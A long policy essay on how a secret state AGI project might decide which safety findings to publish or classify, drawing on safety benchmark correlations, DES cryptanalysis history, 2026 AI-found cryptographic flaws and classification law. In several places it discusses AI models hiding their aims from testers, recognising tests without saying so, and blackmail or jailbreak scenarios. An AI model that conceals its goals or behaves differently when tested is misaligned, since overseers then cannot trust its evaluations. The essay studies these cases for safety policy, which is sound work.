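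Among safety findings, formal proofs reveal the least about capabilities. A formal proof shows that a program meets an exact specification, and a computer can check every step. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists work on verifying ordinary software and on "provable inference" for language models. A proof that the software around a model has no memory errors is of almost no help in training a better model. But a proof written by an AI system is evidence of how good that system is at mathematics and programming. Proof checkers also give developers a huge supply of reliable grades to train on. Publishing a proof is therefore safer than publishing the AI tools that produced it.

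Even negative results help a rival, because they save it from repeating an expensive failure. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers spent a long time on sparse autoencoders, which are separate models trained to break a network's activity into simpler pieces. They then published poor results on practical tasks and gave the approach a lower priority, in an update listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). Nanda and Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains the team's wider move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure progress. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) describes the direction of the team's work since then.

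That release probably did little to advance rivals' capabilities, since it mostly saved them time on safety research. Disclosing a failed training method would be different. In the hypothetical case of a model that hid its aims, telling companies which training technique to avoid might spare them months of capabilities work as well as a dangerous flaw.

### What the benchmarks measure

Ren and colleagues made the main attempt to measure the overlap between safety and capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put the tests on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. They used this combination, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, as each model's capability score.

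They then tested the models on safety benchmarks, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between each benchmark and the capability score. This correlation is 100% if two tests rank the models in the same order, 0% if the rankings are unrelated, and −100% if one ranking is the reverse of the other. Capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low.

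The last column below squares each correlation, which gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in oversight research | 88.8% | 79% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 66% |
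| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% | 62% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in oversight research | 77.7% | 60% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62.1% | 39% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% | 8% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −31.4% | 10% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% | 25% |
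| Sycophancy | Not repeating a user's opinion back | −66.8% | 45% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | 77% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study largely tracked capability, and it was hard to guess in advance which ones would. For example, researchers can measure calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, with either the Brier score or root-mean-square calibration error. In language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had only 20.1%. The Brier score tracks accuracy more closely because it adds a second term to the calibration error, and that term shrinks as the model becomes more accurate.

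These figures show that more capable models do better on ETHICS, but they don't show that training a model on ethics makes it more capable. Ren and colleagues were worried about companies presenting capability gains as safety, while a secret project deciding on a release worries about safety methods that also make models more capable. A high correlation is a reason to suspect a method, but it doesn't show how much more capable the method makes a model.

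The figures are much more useful for deciding whether to release a score, because the sign of the correlation doesn't matter there. Announcing how little a model knew about biological weapons would reveal about as much about its general ability as announcing its result on long passages. Only benchmarks with correlations near zero, such as the one on stereotypes, reveal little. Ren and colleagues also left out transparency, anomaly detection and hidden triggers, because those fields had no well-established benchmarks. Those fields include most of interpretability and monitoring, which are among the work a secret project would most want to share.

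Later work complicates this. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that those for the same capability tend to rank models consistently, while those for refusal, safety detection or bias often disagree, with correlations near or below zero. The safety tests may disagree because a word like "bias" covers several different things, rather than because the tests are bad. Either way, a benchmark's name is not enough to classify a result as separable from capability.

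Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that the choice of metric can change how closely safety scores track capability, even within one benchmark. R-Judge tests whether models can tell safe records of AI agents' actions from unsafe ones. Scores that counted both kinds of record had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.16 for the share of safe records that models recognised as safe, though it had been 0.85 for the first nine models tested. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks also disappeared when the sample grew from seven models to 18. A secret project would have only a few models of its own, so its internal estimates of how much a safety score reveals about capability could be badly wrong.

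Some risks also appear to grow with capability. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in fictional scenarios designed to elicit blackmail or information leaks, but the correlation weakened from −0.44 with 21 models to −0.16 with 40. I would not put much weight on either result yet.

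Tests of actual alignment methods are closer to what a project needs. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text to a model's early training data improved alignment with only a marginal effect on general capabilities. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems looked for ways to fix ten known faults. The experimenters checked that the fixes preserved performance in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, but warn that other abilities may have suffered.

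Both papers tested for a "safety tax", which is what a developer gives up to make a model safer. A low tax strengthens the case for releasing a method because rivals are more likely to adopt it if they give up little. But researchers checking that a method does no damage may not notice what else a rival could do with it, especially if it lets the rival deploy its model more widely.

### Researchers who withheld and researchers who published

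Some alignment researchers concluded years ago that they couldn't reliably separate safety knowledge from capability knowledge. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit, announced that it would keep its research private by default. It was trying to understand more clearly how advanced AI would work, and that understanding could also help people build it.

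The AI company Conjecture adopted an *Information Hazard Policy* to restrict the sharing of information that would bring AGI sooner. Such information is one of the hazards that Bostrom set out to classify in *Information Hazards* (2011). Under the policy, staff share secrets only with people who need to know them, and may tell colleagues only that they are working on a secret project. If asked directly, they should admit that the policy exists and explain why. A secret state project would probably not let its staff admit or explain such a policy.

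These policies protect against uplift that nobody foresaw, but they also prevent outsiders from finding mistakes. The harm they do is hard to judge because outsiders can't see what the researchers withheld.

Anthropic took a middle position that closely resembles the proposal for states. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann et al.) cites its 2023 statement that it rarely published capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress. It does publish safety tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one that turns a model's internal activity into text. One model describes the activity, another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description, and the two are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus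 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Anthropic then released the training code and trained versions of the tool for popular open models, so outsiders could use the method without access to Claude's weights.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, still defends his decision to work on it between 2017 and 2020. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he accepts that such research isn't automatically beneficial and says it should address real alignment problems. But he thought in early 2023 that the method made little difference to companies' profits, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. A commenter found this baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as $10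 billion of research investment would have, largely by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter gave human feedback most of the credit.

Another comment in the thread argues that OpenAI's reinforcement learning researchers would have built the same thing, or something equally good, without the alignment work. This is a strong reply for 2017 to 2020, when people at several organisations had similar ideas and tools. It is weaker for a secret project well ahead of everyone else, since outsiders might need years to make the same discoveries. The $10 billion figure is only a guess, but the commenter who gave it is right that a finding can speed up a race by attracting money and attention, even if its technical content is modest.

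### From mostly separable to inseparable

Researchers haven't measured uplift for most kinds of safety work, so any ranking involves judgment. The ranking here is based on effect and assumes that the recipient doesn't already have the finding.

| Degree of separation | Example | What a recipient gains |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly separable | A formal proof that the software around a model has no memory errors | Safer software, and a clue to the ability of any AI that wrote the proof |
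| Separable with a small leak | Anthropic's tool for turning internal activity into text | A better way to find faults in its own models |
| Mixed | Alignment pretraining | Almost no change in test scores, but a model it can trust with more tasks |
| Separable only at a high cost | A dangerous-capability evaluation with its elicitation methods | Better performance from models it already has; without the methods, outsiders can't properly check the result |
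| Inseparable | Training on human feedback, as of 2022 | A safer model and a much more useful one, from the same training |

A project could move some findings up this table by withholding parts of them, as Anthropic did when it released its tool for open models but kept Claude's weights. That wouldn't have worked for training on human feedback, because the same steps made the model both follow people's intentions and more useful.

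How much a finding helps other developers build more capable AI also changes over time. Every serious AI developer now knows how to train on human feedback, so publishing the 2022 method today would give them almost nothing. Goodfire's result on weak activations could become more useful to them if someone works out how to skip computing those activations and builds a much cheaper model.

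## When the defence reveals the attack: secret cryptanalysis from DES to 2026

The US government has already released a safety measure while hiding the knowledge behind it. In 1977 the National Bureau of Standards adopted a cipher from IBM as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which government offices and banks used for decades. IBM had built DES to resist an attack that almost nobody else knew about. The company published the cipher, but the attack stayed secret until outsiders rediscovered it around 1990.

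### How differential cryptanalysis works

A cipher uses a secret key to turn readable text (plaintext) into unreadable text (ciphertext). Many ciphers do this by mixing in part of the key, replacing small groups of bits with entries from a fixed public table, and repeating these steps several times. Differential cryptanalysis is an attack that exploits a poorly chosen table.

The toy table here replaces a four-bit input with a four-bit output. Each row gives two inputs that differ only in their last bit, and the last column has a 1 wherever the two outputs differ.

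| Two inputs | Their outputs | Output difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0000, 0001 | 1001, 1111 | 0110 |
| 0010, 0011 | 0100, 0010 | 0110 |
| 0100, 0101 | 1011, 0000 | 1011 |
| 0110, 0111 | 0011, 0101 | 0110 |
| 1000, 1001 | 1100, 1010 | 0110 |
| 1010, 1011 | 0001, 0111 | 0110 |
| 1100, 1101 | 0110, 1101 | 1011 |
| 1110, 1111 | 1000, 1110 | 0110 |

Six of the eight pairs give the output difference 0110. In a well-designed table of this size, no output difference would appear in more than two pairs.

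Suppose a toy cipher uses this table twice, and mixes in a different four-bit key before, between and after the two lookups. Mixing in a key means flipping a bit wherever the key has a 1. Both texts in a pair get the same flips, so the difference between them stays the same whatever the key is. An attacker who can get chosen texts encrypted would then do the following:

1. Ask for the ciphertexts of all eight pairs that differ only in the last bit. After the first lookup, six of those pairs must differ by 0110, and the second key can't change that.
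2. Guess the third key, and use the guess to run the last lookup backwards on every ciphertext.
3. Count how many pairs now differ by 0110, and keep the guess with the highest count.

If the second key is 0000, the right guess scores six, one wrong guess scores four, and the other fourteen score three or less. The attacker has found the third key by testing 16 possibilities, whereas trying every combination of the three keys would have taken 4,096 tests.

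More repetitions make this harder because the chances multiply. A pattern that holds three quarters of the time survives 15 lookups about once in 75 tries, while one that holds a quarter of the time survives about once in a billion. The defence is therefore to choose table entries so that no difference comes up too often.

### What IBM hid, and for how long

DES uses eight tables, each of which turns six bits into four. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the design at IBM, published the rules behind the tables in the company's research journal in 1994. One rule was that for any input difference, at most eight of the 32 possible pairs could give the same output difference. Coppersmith wrote that the team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, the team kept the rules secret because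 they would have revealed this attack. The attack worked on many ciphers, and publishing it would have reduced the United States' lead over other countries in cryptography.

The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack around 1990, and by 1992 they had a version that worked on all 16 rounds. It required the victim to encrypt about 2^47 plaintexts chosen by the attacker (140 trillion blocks, or roughly a petabyte) under a single key. That was impractical, so IBM's defence had worked, and it had protected users who didn't know its purpose.

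The secrecy of the design rules also left the public with no good way to tell unfounded worries about DES from justified ones. The NSA had helped with the tables and had also persuaded IBM that a short key of 56 bits was enough. Critics suspected that the unexplained tables hid a trapdoor, a deliberate weakness that would let the agency read everyone's messages. A Senate committee cleared the NSA of tampering in 1978, but outsiders couldn't check its conclusion. The critics turned out to be wrong about the tables, but they were right that the key was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours by trying keys one after another.

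Other people's ciphers also stayed weak. The Japanese company NTT published a cipher called FEAL in 1987, and differential cryptanalysis broke its original version with as few as eight chosen plaintexts. NTT's designers could presumably have avoided this if they had known what IBM knew in 1974. The secrecy may even have hurt DES. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published a different attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needed about 2^43 plaintexts. IBM's tables protected DES much less against this attack than against differential cryptanalysis. Public researchers might have found that weakness sooner if they had known about differential cryptanalysis earlier, though this is a guess.

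### Which alignment findings are like DES

IBM could release the hardened cipher and keep the reason for hardening it secret because everyone used the same cipher, users only had to run it, and its tables didn't make the reason obvious. Some alignment findings meet these conditions. A state AGI project might discover a way of persuading models to ignore their safeguards, train an open model to resist it, and release the model without describing the method. It could do the same with a finished monitor, or with training data from which it had removed harmful examples.

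The DES approach of releasing a hardened product while keeping the attack secret wouldn't work for the finding that a model recognised its tests and hid its aims. The project's hardened product would be its own model, which is secret. The companies in danger train their own models, so they would need to know which technique to stop using. Most alignment methods that developers must apply themselves have this problem.

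Even where the DES approach is possible, it probably wouldn't keep a secret for 16 years now. Mathematicians in the 1970s noticed odd structure in the DES tables and couldn't work out what it was for. A rival today could set thousands of AI agents to comparing a hardened model with an ordinary one.

The NSA also had a motive for secrecy that mostly doesn't apply to findings about preventing loss of control. Weak foreign ciphers helped it read foreign messages, whereas a rival losing control of its AI would endanger Americans too. The motive still applies to findings that work as weapons, such as a way to make a rival's military AI disobey, and a government might be tempted to treat other safety findings the same way.

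### The lattice results that Anthropic published

In 2026 the attacks came from AI models. That July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication was easy to justify.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in grids with hundreds of dimensions. It is a leading type of post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to survive attacks by future quantum computers. Two weeks earlier the company had shown the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes the group as a newly formed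 panel of 21 experts. CIRG released its own statement, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), on the same day as the papers.

The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes them efficient. For a fixed number of structured components, each of size n, the algorithm's running time grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n. Cryptographers had expected it to grow far faster, so making the components bigger adds less security than they had thought.

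The US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, but they keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the weakest versions of both. Older attacks need much less computation and are already infeasible. CIRG expects the new attack to improve but doesn't know whether it will ever threaten real systems. It found the other results reassuring because they strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which lack the pattern.

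NIST (2026) stated on 3 December that it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in the post-quantum standards it sets. It also urged organisations to adopt them faster.

This was a good way to release a dangerous-sounding result. Experts saw it first and could tell the public at once how much it mattered, and anyone can check the mathematics. But it was an easy case, because nobody can run the attack. CIRG asked AI companies to do something harder and report what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had put into each. A list of the systems that resisted would be very useful to defenders, but if a popular system were missing from it, attackers would know where to look.

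### The findings that the companies withheld

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, working separately, had also found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, don't affect the post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies did not publish the flaws, but reported them to the government and restricted access to them. They are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

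The government had mentioned these discoveries three days earlier. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes a joint statement by the NSA and two other US offices that the discoveries affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but pose no "immediate and widespread threat". The statement didn't name the systems, but on the same day the NSA published guidance for the operators of classified and military networks, listing encryption methods to find and remove.

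Outsiders immediately tried to infer the secret discovery from that list. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes that the NSA no longer trusts some elliptic curves, a common basis for encryption on the web, but still accepts others. It also still accepts long enough keys for RSA, an older method that probably depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. He infers that an AI system has found an attack just about good enough to threaten the weaker curves, and that AI has made no progress on factoring. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, concluded from the list that the discovery may be an attack on common 256-bit curves that needs no quantum computer.

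They may be wrong, but within two days they had narrowed the search a great deal. The NSA could hardly have avoided this. DES was a new product, so IBM could harden it before anyone depended on it, without telling anyone to stop using something else. In 2026 the weak systems were already everywhere, so the government had to tell people what to replace. A secret AGI project that warned companies off a training technique would be in the same position.

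Soghoian, a security researcher, points out that NIST's vaguer statement names no algorithms and seems to cover only the published lattice work, so people learned nothing from it about the withheld findings. Rumours spread as a result. The chief executive of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company that the government had briefed, advised people to assume that RSA was affected too, which is hard to reconcile with Bellovin's reading. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush the change and break important systems. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept them for its own use, and he suspects that the government's process for disclosing software flaws doesn't cover attacks on mathematics.

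So the government revealed much of the secret and still left many people confused. It would probably have done better to name the affected systems openly and withhold only the method. Defenders need to know what to replace, and most don't need the details of the attack.

### The request to stop looking

The NSA also wanted less of this research done. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

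VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether every company complied. A Reuters story in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two anonymous sources who claim that all three companies paused, with Google's research at a near standstill since November and Anthropic's on hold since October. If so, the pause didn't stop Anthropic from publishing the lattice papers. The joint statement of 5 December does not announce a pause, and justifies this kind of testing as a way to give defenders time.

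For support, Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose a dangerous discovery, but she objects to slowing down discovery itself. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and she doubts that anyone can keep a mathematical discovery inside one country or a handful of companies. Goldwasser discloses in the article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

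The strength of her argument depends on how quickly others would make the same discovery. IBM and the NSA had about 16 years before that happened. In 2026 two companies separately found weaknesses within months, and one of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. The same source said the pause set Anthropic back nearly two months, which would be most of that lead.

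The risk of theft is the best argument for the NSA's side, because an attack that nobody has discovered can't be stolen. But keeping a method secret for a few months can still be useful. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and every month that attackers lack the method helps others making the same move. That is a reason to guard the findings closely, but a much weaker reason to stop looking for more, since defenders would then learn about the next weakness later, perhaps from an attacker.

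OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, takes a view closer to the government's. Geo News quotes him calling code-breaking a special case in which the government has correctly decided that it gets to choose "who sees what when". According to the same story, the NSA is considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography, and a first look at any significant finding. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. One of its sources warned that the government could classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and then forbid them to read it.

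## How a classification guide could sort safety findings from capability findings

Officials could deal with the cryptographic discoveries of 2026 one at a time because there were only a few. A state AGI project would produce safety findings every week, and most of the people writing them up would have no authority to decide what is secret. They would consult the project's classification guide, its official list of secrets. American agencies were using more than two thousand such guides around 2010, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

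### Writing and applying an entry

The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) divides writing a guide into 13 steps. Before writing any entries, officials find out what other countries and the open literature already know, how long a lead the secret gives, and whether news of it would spur a rival to speed up. They then list the facts that need protection. Each entry gives one fact, its classification level, the reason for classifying it, and the date or event that ends its classification. Short notes explain what the secrecy protects, what damage disclosure would do, and which related facts are unclassified.

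The manual bans ranges such as "Unclassified to Secret", because staff who have to guess will mark too much or too little. By this standard, the hypothetical project's entry for "test results for project models" is too broad because it covers a score, a failure and the cause of the failure, which would reveal very different things to a rival.

Suppose an engineer has a better guide and writes five paragraphs about the model that hid its aims. She marks each paragraph by comparing it with the guide's entries. If only the paragraph containing the score is Secret, the whole memo is still Secret. But under the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (Executive Order 13526, 2009), she should move a small secret portion into a separate addendum whenever practicable. The other four paragraphs can then circulate as an unclassified memo.

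Listing safety findings as unclassified in a guide doesn't make them public. The Defense Department requires a separate review before it releases even declassified information, so a warning can be unclassified and still never be released. Outsiders may not know they could ask for it, because the department doesn't authorise the public release of its guides, including the unclassified ones.

### What the law lets officials keep secret

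The 2009 order still appears to be in force, since the Defense Department based its January 2025 manual on it and no replacement seems to have followed. Officials may classify information only if it falls into one of eight categories and they can identify or describe the damage its disclosure could do to national security. Two of the categories would cover nearly everything an AGI project learned: scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems and projects. Because many safety findings describe a vulnerability, the categories don't separate them from capability findings.

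Several other rules favour release:

- Officials may not use classification to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment.
- They may not classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.
- If there is significant doubt about the need to classify something, they must leave it unclassified.
- They may classify a compilation of harmless facts only if the facts together reveal something secret that none of them reveals alone.

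These protections are weaker than they look. An embarrassing incident report will usually also contain clues about the model's capabilities, which give officials a lawful reason to classify it. Nobody can go to court to enforce the rule against classifying information when the need is in doubt. And almost any research inside a state AGI project would be clearly related to national security, so the exemption for research without that clear link would rarely apply.

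The order also has a gap that matters more for AI than for most weapons. An official deciding whether to classify a fact must consider the harm from disclosing it, but doesn't have to consider the harm from hiding it, such as other companies training the same fault into their models. Officials can weigh the public interest when deciding whether to declassify something, but only in exceptional cases.

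President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in 1985, gives somewhat more protection to research outside the project. It says that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that if the government must control such research when it is federally funded, it should do so by classifying it. The Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in 2001, and it still appears to be in force. But it defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, which excludes most of what a secret project does, so it would mainly help a university team studying alignment on a federal grant. The government could still classify that team's work under the directive, and the Congressional Research Service (2003) raised the possibility of classified basic research after the heads of some research agencies gained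 the power to classify.

Nuclear weapons have a separate and stricter law, the Atomic Energy Act. It defines "Restricted Data" as information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing nuclear material, or using that material to generate power. This information is secret from the moment it is created, without any official having to decide that it should be, and stays secret until the government declassifies it. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) sets out the current government-wide rules for controlling it.

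An alignment method would not be Restricted Data, but a model's correct answers in a test of nuclear weapon design probably would be. If Congress passed a similar law for AI, every safety finding would start out secret and someone would have to justify its release. The original nuclear law, passed in 1946, allowed release only if publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security", and a senior classification official found it difficult to reach that conclusion about anything. In 1954 Congress relaxed the test to "undue risk".

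### How the Manhattan Project drew the line

The builders of the first atomic bomb had to separate science from weapon design quickly. Within three days of the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, the US government published a general account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* gives the rules for what the account could include. Each fact had to meet at least one condition in every row of this table.

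| Test | Either | Or |
|---|---|---|
| Value | It helped readers understand the project as a whole | It was of true scientific interest and likely to help American scientists |
| Novelty | Competent scientists generally knew it | They could deduce or guess it, knowing that the project had succeeded |
| Danger | It had no real bearing on making bombs | Fifteen scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a good college laboratory |

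In the hypothetical case, the fact that a model hid its aims would pass all three tests. The training technique that caused the concealment would fail the novelty test, because outsiders don't know that the technique has this effect and couldn't guess it from the concealment alone. The Smyth rules mostly allowed the release of what outsiders already knew or nearly knew, so they would block the most useful warnings.

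Smyth's report also helped to protect the remaining secrets. OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports* explains that officials expected a selective release to make the rest easier to keep secret. In the foreword to Smyth's report, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, warned that anyone who disclosed or obtained more without permission would face severe penalties under the Espionage Act. An AGI project could likewise use a safety report to set limits on what its scientists may discuss.

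In November 1945 Groves asked the chemist Richard Tolman to draft a policy for declassifying the project's research. Tolman's committee, which included Robert Oppenheimer, didn't believe that hiding scientific information could help national security in the long term. It thought that there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but that it would weaken the country disastrously perhaps twenty years later.

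The committee listed eight reasons for release, including advancing general science and both military and civilian nuclear technology, and three against: harm to military security, to the American position in international talks, and to patents. It then sorted the project's topics into those to declassify at once, those to consider declassifying, and those to keep secret. This seems a better test than the one in the 2009 order, because reviewers had to consider what secrecy would do to science. But officials who expect the AGI race to be over in five years could use the committee's reasoning to keep nearly everything secret.

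### Which facts about bomb safety came out

The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946 to the Present* (2002), known as RDD-8, lists more than half a century of such decisions. According to its overview, the fact that weapons have safety features, such as explosives that are hard to set off by accident, is generally unclassified. In 1972 officials released "the mere fact" that some American weapons were inherently safe and that inert material in a weapon's core could make it safe.

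More technical facts came out later. In 1993 the department released the safety factor of the gas reservoirs in weapons, which is the ratio of the test pressure to the highest pressure expected in use. In 1998 it released general information about reservoir design but withheld hardware and test information that would reveal engineering details or the technology in specified weapons. Further decisions on some topics took decades. The Federation of American Scientists' *Department of Energy Declassification Decisions* includes a 2014 decision on the inert-material method, 42 years after the release of the mere fact.

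Officials declassified facts about nuclear weapons accidents piecemeal. In 1967 they declassified the $164,000 salvage value of a bomb recovered off Palomares, Spain. It took them until 1974 to declassify the facts that the accident had involved four bombs and that the conventional explosives in two had detonated on hitting the ground.

The general pattern for nuclear weapons was to admit that a safety feature existed and withhold most of the engineering details. This worked because the public wanted reassurance and had no use for those details. If an AGI project copied this pattern, AI companies would learn that a fix existed but not how to apply it.

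A 1998 decision in the Department of Energy's 2001 edition of the list is a better precedent. It allows officials, in an accident or other emergency, to disclose which non-nuclear hazardous materials a weapon contains and the maximum amounts. An AGI project could decide in advance that some facts will stop being secret when outsiders are in danger. The same edition records a 1973 decision to release the fact that permissive action links, the coded switches on weapons, can lock after too many wrong tries.

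Even a list of declassified information can be hard to obtain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002* reports that the Department of Energy marked RDD-8, its list of declassification decisions, "Official Use Only" and released it after the Federation filed a freedom-of-information request. Earlier editions had been public.

### A safety tool made with secret knowledge

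In August 2025 Anthropic announced a tool that uses nuclear secrets without disclosing them. The tool is a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories, and it flags conversations that may be attempts to get help with nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the aim as distinguishing a scientist asking about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets.

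The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after the nuclear arsenal, spent a year testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. It then wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier and ran it on hundreds of invented prompts, and the NNSA checked the results. This process let both sides keep their secrets and let Anthropic keep its users' conversations private.

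The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%, which implies that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful. Hardly any conversations in real use are harmful, so false alarms matter much more there. If the test had 400 prompts, about 108 were harmless, and zero errors in 108 tries is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 3%. At that rate, nearly all the flags in real traffic would be false. Anthropic found that the classifier did flag innocent conversations about events in the Middle East. A second system cleared them by reading several flagged conversations together.

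Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes as security theatre Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon. She argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. Her challenge is fair, but a model might also help someone build a weapon by combining public facts, which is the danger the rule on compilations addresses. The NNSA presumably learned how real that danger is from its year of testing. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the results, so outsiders can't settle the argument.

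The classifier project showed that experts can write a shareable version of secret knowledge if asked. Anthropic deployed the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic and offered its approach to other developers through an industry body. An AGI project could likewise deploy a monitor for hidden aims and offer its approach to other developers.

### A draft guide for an AGI project

The entries in this draft are illustrative and don't come from any government's guide. They assume the government has admitted that the project exists.

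| | Fact | Level | Secrecy ends | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model hid its aims from its testers | Unclassified | – | Other developers need the warning |
| 2 | How often it did so on a named test | Secret | When a public model has a similar published result, or after one year | Shows how strong the model is |
| 3 | The training step that caused it, if outside developers use that step | Unclassified | – | They may be creating the same fault |
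| 4 | The training step that caused it, if only the project uses it | Secret | When an outside developer adopts it, or after five years | Shows rivals a new way to train |
| 5 | A fix that doesn't raise capability scores | Unclassified | – | Makes other models safer with little uplift |
| 6 | A fix that raises capability scores | Secret | When someone publishes a similar method, or after two years | Helps rivals build stronger models |
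| 7 | A way of detecting hidden aims that works on a freely available model | Unclassified | – | Outsiders can check it for themselves |
| 8 | Elicitation methods and unpublished test questions | Secret | After two years | Can improve performance, and publication spoils the test |
| 9 | Recordings of the secret model's internal activity | Top Secret | After ten years | Could help a rival copy the model |
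| 10 | How long staff trusted the model, and which check failed | Unclassified | – | Teaches others; embarrassment is not a lawful reason for secrecy |

Two additions to the Defense Department's format would help. Every secret entry should include a note on who might be harmed by not knowing the fact, which would fill the gap in the 2009 order. The project should also have to publish unclassified safety findings within, say, 30 days, unless a named official objects in writing.

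### Two hard cases

Training on human feedback is a good test of entries 5 and 6 because its value to developers is now well known. OpenAI's 2022 paper reported that this training lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard language tests, though people strongly preferred the trained model's answers. An official who looked only at the scores would have applied entry 5 and released one of the decade's most commercially valuable methods as a harmless fix.

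The entries should therefore also count it as a capability gain when users prefer the model more. Human feedback would then fall under entry 6 and start out secret, though it might not stay secret for long, since another organisation could have published a similar method. That seems about right to me. But the revised entry would also cover a fix whose only benefit was that people liked a more honest model, and some of those fixes would be well worth releasing.

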